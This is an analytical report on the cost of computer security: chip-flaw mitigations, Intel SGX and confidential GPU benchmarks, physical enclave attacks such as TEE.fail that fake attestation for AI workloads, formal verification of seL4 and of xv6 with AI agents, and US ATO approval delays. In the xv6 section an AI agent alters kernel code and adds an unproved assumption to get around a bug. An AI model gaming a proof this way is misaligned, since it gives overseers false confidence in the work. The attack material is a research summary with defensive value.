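A zero means the processor no longer needs the defence. Switching memory maps and clearing buffers took hundreds of cycles until Intel removed the underlying flaw, and none afterwards. This looks more like the Windows XP update that ended the worms than like a learning curve. Newer chips still need to clear predictions, and doing so has become faster, though unevenly. AMD's processors never had the Meltdown flaw or the leaking buffers, so their overhead on LEBench was low from the start, and the tenfold fall applies only to Intel.

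A chip without a flaw is at least as safe as an older chip that needs software to work around that flaw. For Meltdown and the leaking buffers, protection therefore held steady or improved while the slowdown almost disappeared. But owners had to buy a new processor to benefit, and Behrens expected the older ones to remain in use for years.

JavaScript did not improve because even the newest processors still work ahead before checks finish, which is the behaviour Spectre exploits. The flaw is hard to remove because much of their speed comes from working ahead. Firefox adds an instruction before each list access, which slows it by about 4 per cent on Octane 2, and another to its object type checks, which slows it by about 6 per cent. Much of the remaining slowdown came from blocking a separate leak called Speculative Store Bypass. Years after that flaw was discovered, Behrens knew of no processor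 from either company that reported being free of it.

Measurements taken with default settings also understate the slowdown from full protection. Keeping the defence against Speculative Store Bypass always on slowed one calculation benchmark by as much as 34 per cent, and the slowdown tended to be worse on newer chips. Linux therefore applies the defence only to some programs. Firefox was among them until January 2022, when a new version of Linux stopped switching the defence on automatically for programs of that kind. Repeating the JavaScript test with the new version would probably show a lower overhead, but only because Firefox had lost a defence. Linux developers also left hyperthreading on by default, even for chips where it allows leaks between the two tasks it lets a processor core run at once. They judged the risk acceptable given how much speed would be lost by turning it off. An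 organisation that fears state attackers might not accept those risks, and its overhead could be far above the default figures.

Better software can also reduce the slowdown on old processors. Behrens helped build Ward, an experimental operating system that handles many of a program's calls with only that program's own data in the memory map. Other programs' secrets are not in the map during those calls, so Ward can skip the slow defences. This removed as much as half of the overhead on older processors. The protection depends on the assumption that a processor working ahead cannot reach data outside its current or previous memory maps.

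Behrens was cautiously optimistic about later flaws. The three attacks whose defences still slowed new chips considerably all dated from the first months of the problem. Researchers found many more over the next three years, but chipmakers quickly fixed them in hardware or software blocked them with little slowdown. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, is more pessimistic. She agrees that flaws like Meltdown have proved manageable, but argues that almost any of a processor's prediction mechanisms could lead to a new form of Spectre. The common defences, even in combination, stop only a small subset of the known forms. She expects "many generations of hardware debilitated by performance penalties" if the industry keeps patching each new variant.

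The benchmarks cannot settle this disagreement because they end with chips from 2021. Researchers have continued to find processor flaws, including Downfall, which the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists under 2023. The 3 per cent figure does not include the slowdown from defending against flaws discovered after the tests.

### Intel SGX and the protection it gave up

Hardware enclaves have a longer performance record. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), first sold in processors for personal computers, kept a program's data encrypted in memory and blocked even the operating system from reading it. *Securing the Storage Data Path with SGX Enclaves*, a 2018 paper, traced the slowdown to memory encryption, entering and leaving an enclave, and protection against replay attacks, which replace current data with an old copy.

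To detect a replay, the processor kept a counter for each block of data, more counters to protect those counters, and so on up a tree. Protecting more memory requires a deeper tree, which takes longer to check (*SecScale*, 2024). The first generation of SGX could efficiently protect only 256 megabytes. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) found that programs ran at full speed while their data fitted in the processor's cache, but slowed sharply once the data outgrew it. Databases typically ran tens or hundreds of times slower.

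Enclaves were still not fully protected, because an attacker could learn secrets by watching which parts of the cache they used. *DR.SGX* (2017) hid the pattern by repeatedly shuffling the locations of the data, which slowed programs by an average factor of 3.4, or 9.3 with the most frequent shuffling.

The second generation, built for servers, raised the limit to 512 gigabytes per processor. Lutsch, El-Hindi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Analytical Query Processing in Intel SGXv2*, tested it by matching rows from two database tables. Unprotected code processed 1,483 million rows a second. The same method inside an enclave processed 758 million, largely because of a defence against information leaks that was active only there. After the researchers rewrote the code to avoid this slowdown, it reached 1,422 million, 4 per cent below the unprotected rate.

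They also tried a method that other programmers had designed for the first generation's tiny memory. On the new hardware it processed only 59 million rows a second, because it avoided a problem that no longer existed and left many of the processor's cores idle. Like Benkard's aircraft maker, database programmers could apply only part of their experience to the next model.

The new hardware was faster partly because it offered less protection. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that Intel removed the counter tree because it slowed the system and used memory. Intel found other ways to stop malicious software from tampering with an enclave's data or replaying it, including a marker in memory that shows whether protected code wrote the data. But the new design no longer detects tampering or replay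 by someone with physical access to the memory. It still encrypts the data, which keeps the contents secret from a physical attacker who sees the encrypted version once, but not from one who watches it change.

Whether the overhead of protection fell therefore depends on the attacker. Customers worried about malicious software got similar protection with much less slowdown, while those worried about someone tampering with the server got a faster product that protected them less. Lutsch and colleagues deliberately measured only speed, so their benchmark could not detect this reduction in protection.

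### Running AI models on protected GPUs

AI companies need protection for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for large models. Nvidia's confidential mode extends an enclave from the main processor to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study partly supported by Intel, found that a language model running on Nvidia's H100 generated text 4 to 8 per cent more slowly in this mode. The slowdown shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. However, the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or protect the direct links between GPUs.

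Other tests of the same generation found much larger slowdowns. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. As a share of the unprotected speed, which most other studies use, the losses are about 15 and 17 per cent. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested the closely related H200 and found a loss of 63 per cent when it handled one request at a time and 35 per cent when it handled 64 at once.

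These tests used different models, software and host machines, and the measured overhead for a single generation of GPUs ranges from 4 to 63 per cent. Comparing one study of an old chip with one of a new chip is therefore weak evidence of whether the overhead is falling.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain the spread. Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight B200 GPUs, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and changed only the confidential-computing settings between paired runs. Unlike the H100, Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs.

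| Setup | Overhead |
|---|---|
| One GPU, stock software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |
| Eight GPUs, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The training figures measure extra time per step, while the others measure lost throughput. Asad and Grunseid trace almost all the overhead to communication, since the GPU computes at nearly full speed in confidential mode.

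Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay on each exchange between the main processor and the GPU. Sending a command takes 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command must then cross an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, and the extra 12 microseconds on each lengthened the step from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8.

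Engineers can avoid most of this overhead by recording a long sequence of commands and sending it as a single bundle. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent one by one, but only 4 per cent longer when they were bundled. Handling more requests at once also helps, because each step then does more work for the same fixed overhead.

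The loss of more than a third with stock software had a related cause. Normally the GPU starts on the next piece of text while the main processor is still collecting the last one. Confidential mode made the GPU wait for each collection to finish. A patch moved the collection to a separate worker so the GPU could continue, and this removed almost all of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured the patched loss on a model about nine times larger than the one they used for the stock loss, so the two percentages are hard to compare directly. But they report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.7 milliseconds to 5.6, the same as without protection.

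The speedup came from a software patch that ran on the same chip and left the encryption in place, so it is stronger evidence of learning than the faster SGX, which had lost some of its protection. The patch can also spread easily, because one team can write it and everyone else can install it. In mid-2026, however, it was not yet standard in the common software for running models, so a company that used the stock version would still have the full slowdown.

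Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds work for every byte, which slows the links by about 10 to 18 per cent. Bundling commands doesn't help, and neither does handling more requests, because more requests generate more traffic. Training slows the most because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Engineers can reduce the traffic by dividing a model among fewer GPUs. With one large model, four GPUs produced 94 per cent as much text as eight and had half the overhead. But Asad and Grunseid regard the remaining overhead as a hardware limit that software cannot remove. At an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent, protecting a training run that needs $1 billion of computing would cost another $100 million to $130 million.

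The overhead of protecting frontier training could be higher than these tests suggest. The study covered a single server, whereas the largest training runs use many. Confidential mode blocks a common method of moving data directly between GPUs in different machines, so the data must take a slower route. It also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, which adds labour that speed tests don't measure.

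Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in showing that the overhead is low. Their speed results are still fairly credible, because they ran paired tests, explained the mechanism in detail, and reported high losses with stock software, which runs against that interest. They did not test the system's security, and state that they took its guarantees as given.

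### Physical attacks on enclaves

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that broke those guarantees on current hardware. The researchers placed a device between a server's main processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data into the same output, so repeated patterns revealed secrets. The attack worked on enclaves from both Intel and AMD. Similar attacks earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only with an older type of memory.

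The secrets included keys that Intel processors use to prove to a remote customer that an enclave is genuine. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers used this method to run AI programs outside any enclave while passing Nvidia's check that confidential mode was on. An AI company that relied on such a check could send its model weights to a machine whose operator was free to copy them.

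The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues argue that the earlier figure was a large overestimate, and they saved money by buying outdated equipment second-hand, so the difference does not prove that attacks became 170 times cheaper. Defenders who had treated the price as a barrier still had less protection than they thought.

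Chuang and colleagues connect the weakness to the redesign that made SGX faster. They call the newer encryption a step back from the version in personal computers, a tradeoff Intel accepted to protect far more memory. Intel's engineers had said publicly in 2021 that the new design would not stop a physical attacker who could watch encrypted data change. Four years later, researchers showed that such an attack was practical and cheap.

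Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that its products don't promise to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for another physical attack that the company also considers out of scope.

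Many customers buy enclaves because they do not want to trust whoever runs the server. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises exaggerated promises by companies that use the technology. A threat model that excludes physical attacks suits a company that runs models in its own guarded building much better than one that rents machines from a stranger. Even a guarded building may not protect against a state that can bribe or plant a technician.

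Intel told the researchers that it could not correct the encryption in existing processors with an update. In response, some customers check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only particular processors they know are in a secure place. Both methods make the customer depend again on locks, guards and staff vetting, which cost money but don't slow the processor. A benchmark run before and after TEE.fail would show the same overhead, even though keeping the same protection against a physical attacker now costs more.

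Attackers can also exploit enclaves without physical access. A research tool, TDXRay, let a server's operator recover users' prompts to a language model by tracking how an Intel enclave used its memory. In *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as known and out of scope for its own enclaves, and advises software developers to write programs that leak less. *DR.SGX* showed that hiding a program's memory use can slow it several times over. Following AMD's advice could therefore add far more overhead than the few per cent in recent benchmarks.

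Some attacks fall within the vendors' threat models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one in which malicious start-up software on a server leaves part of the processor's memory system unlocked, which lets the server's operator read data inside an AMD enclave. AMD explicitly treats that start-up software as untrusted, so its enclaves should have withstood the attack. If a fix for such a flaw slows the processor, the overhead will rise again, as it did after Spectre and Meltdown.

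## Project records: the labour of proving software secure

The main overhead of formal verification is labour rather than slower computing. A few projects have recorded that labour, and most worked on a kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls memory and devices and keeps programs separate, so a flaw in it can defeat the protections of all the software running on it.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

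In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, set out to build a kernel that would earn A1, the highest rating in the US government's product evaluation scheme. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes how the kernel let one of Digital's VAX computers run several isolated operating systems at once, while customers kept using their existing systems and applications.

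That compatibility took extra work. A kernel of this kind has to take control whenever the operating systems above it try to affect the real machine, but several VAX instructions let them do this without giving the kernel control. Digital's engineers had to modify the processor's built-in microcode and fit four levels of privilege into three.

Security requirements also discouraged new features. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026, translated from a 2012 Japanese article) lists the US Defense Department's requirements for the part of a system that enforces access rules. It had to resist tampering, be impossible for programs to bypass, and be small enough to check completely. Each feature added for customers makes the last requirement harder to meet.

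Digital cancelled the kernel before selling it. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) lists the effects of keeping the kernel small and verifying it, and the reasons for the cancellation, among the project's main lessons. Without sales, no customers shared the cost of the work or gained protection from it.

Members of the team used some of this experience to design support for virtual machines into Alpha, Digital's next processor. But nobody wrote down the reasons for those features, partly because the project was cancelled. Benkard found the same kind of forgetting at the aircraft maker, and it is a particular danger in a field with so few projects.

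### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof about software begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. For a single operation, the statement usually gives a condition that holds beforehand, the code, and a condition that must hold afterwards.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a theorem about seL4, a small kernel that controls access through tokens called capabilities. The theorem states that if the kernel's memory contains no references to objects that no longer exist, it will still contain none after the kernel swaps two valid capabilities. Human experts proved this in three steps, using theorems they had proved earlier.

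A program called a proof assistant checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Users therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do have to trust the checker, which is fairly small. They also have to trust that the theorem states what they care about and that its description of the computer is accurate.

### Why proofs took more labour than code

Kit was the first kernel whose program researchers verified directly, according to Hashimoto and colleagues. It had about 300 lines of machine code and ran on an imaginary computer. seL4 was far more practical, and Heiser and Elphinstone describe it as the first operating system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation.

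That verification took about 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that 8,700 lines of C code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for every line of code. Supporting material brought the total to about 200,000 lines. The team verified about 435 lines of code per person-year, or roughly two per working day.

Proofs are long because a person has to spell out arguments that a programmer would take for granted. The difficulty also grows faster than the program. Donaldson cites an analysis of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement twice as long would need about four times as much proof. People find it hard to tell how close they are to finishing, because a minor theorem may turn out to need an extra assumption, which they must then carry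 through every theorem that depends on it. Few engineers have the necessary skills, and the work is difficult to divide among those who do.

Changing verified code requires more proof work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or a twentieth of the original effort. The critics Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that verifying a modified program might be no easier than verifying the original. A team that needs a person-year to re-verify its kernel will also hesitate to change it, even to improve security.

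### Verifying xv6 with AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a much faster verification in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. They finished in 102 days, including the time they spent developing their proof method.

The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few permitted error messages. This holds however the work of eight processor cores overlaps, and despite power failures. The guarantee covers the kernel and several small programs that run on it. A separate part of the proof shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel, even an unverified one.

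The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines. Tools generated 331,000 of them, and AI agents wrote the rest. The part about the kernel itself has about 109 lines for every line of code, nearly six times seL4's ratio. Proofs have therefore become longer even as people spend less time writing them. One reason is that Kaashoek and Zeldovich reasoned about the exact bytes of the compiled program to avoid having to trust the compiler. They also let the agents write many special-purpose arguments where human experts would have wanted a single general one.

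The work uncovered 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a text-search program, one in the official description of the RISC-V processor, and one in a tool that translates this description for a proof assistant. One kernel bug let a processor core run leftover instructions from an earlier program, because the kernel did not clear the core's store of recent instructions. The bug in the processor description let one core restore access to a piece of memory after another core had removed it.

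The researchers used Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, which ran for 2,153 hours in total. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The researchers also rented cloud computers, but they do not say how much these cost. They typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, with a median length of 13 words. These counts omit about 9 per cent of the sessions, because the software had deleted the records.

Many prompts just told an agent to finish a proof, but the researchers still had to design the overall argument. Agents were poor at finding useful abstractions. When they worked on the file system, they described the contents of individual disk blocks, and their specifications grew too long and fragile to finish. They succeeded only after the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. On other tasks, agents worked unproductively for days until the researchers discarded the work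 and restarted with a more precise goal. One agent altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not noticed.

Agents also made changes much less work. The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6, and could time 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change with it.

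These figures are not directly comparable with seL4's person-year, because most of the xv6 updates only shifted the addresses of existing code, while the seL4 team had added a substantial feature. But routine re-proving now takes so little human time that it need not deter engineers from fixing their software.

### Comparing xv6 with seL4

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
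| Total proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Recorded effort | About 20 person-years | Two researchers and AI agents over 102 days |
| Processor cores covered | One | Eight |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Outside the proof | Included |
| Proof against information leaks between programs | Yes, added later | No |

The effort for xv6 is recorded in calendar time, but this still gives an upper bound on the labour. If both researchers had worked on all 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, less than one person-year of 230 working days and under a twentieth of the effort for seL4.

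The two projects proved different things, so this fall does not measure a change in the labour needed for the same level of protection. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets, so a Spectre attack, which steals data without corrupting the kernel, could succeed without contradicting their theorem. They also did not prove that the system will always keep making progress, so a kernel that froze would still satisfy the theorem. In other respects they attempted more than the seL4 team, since xv6 includes a file system and runs on several cores.

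They also started with better tools. They adapted Iris, a logic for programs that run at the same time, and used a detailed description of the RISC-V processor that its standards body had adopted. Neither existed when the seL4 team published its proof in 2009. The researchers had rare experience too. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both had helped verify file systems over the previous decade. The 102 days exclude the years they spent acquiring that knowledge, and a company without such experts would probably need longer.

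Even so, AI must account for a large part of the saving. After finishing, the researchers asked an agent to translate the whole proof from the proof assistant Rocq to another, Lean. With some supervision, it produced a version that was half as long and took a fifth of the time to check. People would rarely have attempted such a translation by hand. The researchers also doubt that human experts would have been willing to repair the proofs each time the kernel was recompiled.

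### How much proof writing AI can replace

The test by He and colleagues is more controlled because it held the theorems constant. They trained small language models on existing seL4 proofs and had them suggest proofs one step at a time. Other software repaired faulty suggestions, discarded dead ends and tried to finish the proof when the search stalled. The best version proved 77.6 per cent of the test theorems.

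Most of those theorems had short proofs. The theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved about 20 per cent of the theorems whose human proofs ran to more than ten lines. The share of theorems proved can therefore overstate the labour saved. If a project has nine one-line proofs and one proof of 91 lines, a tool that handles only the short ones proves 90 per cent of the theorems but replaces 9 per cent of the lines.

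The study's best-known result is an average saving of 71.1 per cent of expert effort. The researchers calculated this from finished human proofs, not by timing anyone at work. They gave the system the opening part of a proof and tested whether it could complete the rest, then repeated the test with longer openings. If the system needed the first 30 per cent of a proof, they counted a saving of 70 per cent.

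This method assumes that every line takes equal effort and that the expert starts in the right direction. In practice, much of the work is finding that direction, and abandoned attempts do not appear in the finished proof. The paper's formula also multiplies each group of theorems by the fraction of the proof that the expert supplied, but a saving should depend on the fraction that the system completed. The figure is better read as a rough measure of how much proof text AI can supply than as a forecast of a project's wage bill.

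In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof that the program met it. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the argument. On the narrower task of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most tasks involved a single function, so the results provide little evidence about designing the proof of a whole kernel.

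According to Donaldson, the important change in AI's ability to write proofs came with the best models of late 2025. He had spent years on software testing because formal methods would not scale, but he now thinks projects that once required heroic effort may become routine. With British government funding, he and his colleagues have started a project called Keystone to build formally verified software for running language models. If it succeeds, AI companies could reuse its proofs instead of paying for their own.

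### Whether verification now saves labour

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, goes further and argues that verification is no longer an overhead. AI agents produce code and proofs quickly but make confident mistakes, so a person who had to review everything would soon fall behind. A proof checker removes most of that review, which in Hickey's view allows one person to direct so much machine work safely.

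Hickey tested the idea himself by directing a group of agents, using consumer AI subscriptions. In five weeks, the agents produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler and the design of a small processor. They wrote more than 320,000 lines of proof, none of which Hickey reviewed by hand.

The processor is less thoroughly verified than the mathematics. In the version he measured, about 32 per cent of the flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits, came from designs checked in Lean. The agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. Other tools compared successive versions of the design but could not provide the same kind of end-to-end proof.

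Hickey recorded his own time only for 4.86 days near the end. He worked 37 hours and 21 minutes in that period, or about 7.7 hours a day with no days off. The agents had already proved all the main theorems by then, so his records don't show how much human time those theorems took. He warns that he is a specialist in formal methods, that his records cannot yield a cost per theorem, and that other people might get different results.

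He tried to measure the overhead of verification directly by calculating a ratio, but the ratio varied by a factor of 52 across three runs. In one run, it fell within the range of 10 to 100 times that he had claimed to have avoided. He withdrew the figure the same day.

Hickey shows that one expert can now verify far more than before, so verification takes less labour than it did. To show that it saves labour overall, he would need a second team to build the same system with the same agents, using ordinary tests and review instead of proofs, and to reach similar reliability. Without that comparison, the overhead could have fallen a great deal and still be above zero.

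The xv6 project partly supports his reasoning. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix for a file-system bug but worried that it might break something else. Once they had proved the kernel correct with the fix in place, they were confident enough to adopt it. The proof replaced some of the review and testing that such a change would normally need. But verification is still an overhead for existing software. xv6 already worked well enough for teaching, and verifying it added 102 days of work.

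Proving software secure also competes with cheaper ways of finding bugs. Donaldson turned to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, because fuzzing worked on software with millions of lines of code. AI bug-finding is another option. Neither can prove that no bugs remain, but an organisation that can tolerate some risk may reasonably prefer them. Hickey's argument is strongest for new software that AI writes faster than people can read and that must withstand very capable attackers.

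### What people still have to do

As proofs take less work, deciding what to prove makes up more of the work that remains. A specification can leave out something obvious. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the original items, a program that returns an empty list will satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their benchmark that allowed trivial solutions of this kind. AI translation introduced some of the errors, and human authors made others.

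Security makes a specification harder to write because engineers have to anticipate what an attacker might want. A kernel proven never to crash can still leak model weights. Someone has to decide which information must stay secret and from whom, and identify the routes by which it might escape. When attackers discover a new route, engineers may need to prove a new theorem as well as repair the existing proof.

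People must also read the final theorem statement carefully. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crashes guaranteed nothing about files that users had saved, because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The proof was valid, and the checker had accepted it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They found out only when they asked an agent whether the work was finished.

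Reading a theorem's statement can take substantial work. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, of which 1,591 describe the permitted behaviour and most of the rest describe memory and devices. The description of the processor adds another 21,212 lines. Together, the definitions and the processor description are almost four times as long as the kernel.

Hickey tries to reduce this burden by having his agents write a simpler version of each theorem and prove that it follows from the original. The simpler version may omit part of what the agents proved, but it cannot overstate the result. He also writes down his aims in ordinary language before work begins and has agents look for gaps in them. A person still has to judge whether the simplified guarantee is the one the system needs.

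The model of the hardware needs checking too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies between the results and their model. For example, the disk in their model always handled requests in order, while the emulator sometimes rearranged them. They corrected that error and revised the proof, but such tests cannot show that no other errors remain. A model that describes only normal behaviour also leaves out physical attacks, such as the one in which the TEE.fail researchers connected a device to a server's memory.

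Other projects can reuse a good hardware model. The next team to verify a RISC-V kernel can start with the corrected processor description, and every error it finds will help later teams. This part of the work should shrink as the field gains experience. Specifications are harder to share, because each new system has its own secrets to protect, and somebody must understand them well enough to write the theorem.

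## Administrative records: how long government security approval takes

Before a US agency can use a system, an official must grant it an Authorization to Operate (ATO), even if its processor is well protected or its kernel has a proof. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures on how long this takes and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage of it, although decades of approvals ought to show whether the wait shortens with practice.

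People also measure approval time from different starting points. Programme managers count from the award of the contract, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and approving officials from the day they receive a complete package. One project could take 24 months by the first measure and three by the last, and both figures would be accurate. Carroll therefore worked from official documents, testimony and the accounts of people who handle approvals. Such evidence can show where projects are delayed, but not whether the average wait has changed.

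### Where the time goes in the Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the Risk Management Framework to help agencies comply with the federal law on information security. The framework has seven steps, numbered 0 to 6, and some of the worst delays come before step 0.

A programme must first find an authorizing official, the senior leader who can accept a system's risk on the government's behalf. No central directory lists these officials, and the Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each responsible for an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. Carroll imagines a manager who wants several military services to use a swarm of commercial drones. The manager could plausibly approach the Air Force's official for aircraft, the Army's for base security or the Navy's for research. Even the right official may have a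 backlog of more than a year. This happened to a real programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Some contractors shop around for an official who has more time or demands less paperwork, so how strict the check is can depend on who is available.

In step 0 (Prepare), the official's organisation sets its own rules, templates and expectations, which outsiders often cannot see. Some forms are on internal portals that require a particular service's credentials, and some offices mark even blank templates as sensitive. As a result, contracts can be incomplete or vague. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts without cybersecurity process requirements. Some contracts told the company only to "comply with the RMF".

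Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, the slowest of which took 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. Unclear or inaccessible expectations contributed to delays in the projects that took over a year. The sample is small, and a firm that sells help with the approval process has some incentive to describe it as difficult.

Step 1 (Categorize) determines how sensitive the system's information is. For sensitive but unclassified data, the stricter of two levels applies if the system counts as a "national security system", and commanders tend to think that theirs does. Moving up a level halfway through is more disruptive than starting there, so many programmes choose the stricter level as a precaution, even for a development environment that may not need it. They adopt the extra controls because the rules are unclear, regardless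 of what attackers can do.

In step 2 (Select), the programme chooses its controls from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. NIST expects organisations to tailor the list, but officials rarely write down which controls matter most to them. Some accept a few critical controls at first, while others want all the controls in place before they approve, because they fear a programme will stop improving its security once it has permission to operate.

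Step 3 (Implement) covers the technical protections, the written procedures and the evidence that both exist. Shared computing platforms can save a lot of work, because an application designed for a platform the government has already approved can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required controls. Software can also generate much of the evidence, but the government restricts access to its repositories so tightly that people often have to copy the files by hand.

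Step 4 (Assess) can be anything from a telephone conversation to a physical audit. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask cloud projects for irrelevant hardware documents. In step 5 (Authorize), the package waits for an official who may oversee hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. A busy official may judge a package partly by whether it looks familiar, and can return it because a document is missing, which restarts the wait. Officials have little reason to hurry, because a breach may damage their careers but nobody holds them responsible for a delay.

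An ATO can last three years, though programmes with only one year of funding may get a one-year ATO. Step 6 (Monitor) is meant to keep the approval current through continuous checks, which became a formal requirement in 2014. Few programmes manage this, so officials review most systems again only when their approval expires.

Carroll estimates that a disproportionate share of the time for a first approval passes before the programme implements any controls. She presents her timeline as illustrative, since it rests on individual experiences. If she is right, the government could remove much of the delay without weakening security, because looking for an official or waiting for a password does not protect the system. Her account of the intelligence agencies gives this view some support. They protect more sensitive data than most military programmes, but she reports that their approvals can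 be faster because they have a flatter organisation, one process and shared services with stable funding.

Approval delays can even make systems less secure. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company's classified cloud regions can end up with less secure designs than its commercial ones because newer designs take so long to approve.

### Fast approvals for established programmes

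Some military programmes report approval in 90 days or even one day. Many of these claims involve continuous authorization, which Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, established in 2018. The official approves the process developers use to build, test and release software, rather than one version of the software. Developers can then release each update that passes the automated checks without a new authorization to operate (ATO). The Air Force added a fast track in 2019 for applications that run on approved cloud platforms, and in 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria for continuous authorization. To qualify, a programme must monitor its controls continuously, defend its system actively and build security into its software development.

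Carroll found that nearly all the dramatic claims come from programmes that had already paid for automation and built a relationship with their approving official. Continuous authorization made their later updates much faster but did not make a first approval easier to get.

Organisations therefore seem to learn. By its second approval, a programme has its credentials, knows which documents the official expects and has software that produces them. But much of this knowledge concerns one official's preferences, so a company new to defence cannot acquire it by reading about the programme's success, and often cannot see what others have learned.

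The faster approvals may have other explanations besides learning. A programme spreads the one-time work of building its automation over every later update. An official may also examine a familiar team less closely. That is sensible if the team has earned trust, but the time saved still comes from checking less.

Average approval times can hide the difference between established programmes and newcomers. Suppose a first approval takes 18 months and the approval of an update takes one month. If half of an agency's approvals are first approvals, the average is 9.5 months. If updates grow to nine-tenths of approvals, the average falls to 2.7 months, even though neither kind of approval has become faster.

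### Why reciprocity fails

Reciprocity could let newcomers benefit from others' experience by sparing them a repeat assessment. Carroll identifies three obstacles. First, officials require different controls and documents, even for similar missions. Second, they have trouble finding and interpreting each other's work. They cannot search across the repositories, the original official must manually approve access to each package, and somebody then has to work out which findings still apply to the new use. Third, officials gain little by accepting someone else's judgment, so many programmes give up on reciprocity and upload the old documents into a new package.

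In Carroll's example, the drone manager obtains an Air Force ATO and offers the package to the Army. The Army's official dislikes the format, values different controls and declines to approve the system. The manager could appeal to the department's chief information officer, but units in the field need the drones, so the manager builds a second package. Because the drones also handle raw intelligence data, they need a third approval from the intelligence agencies, which have their own legal authority and procedures. The paperwork grows with every new customer, whereas design costs are normally spread over more buyers as sales rise.

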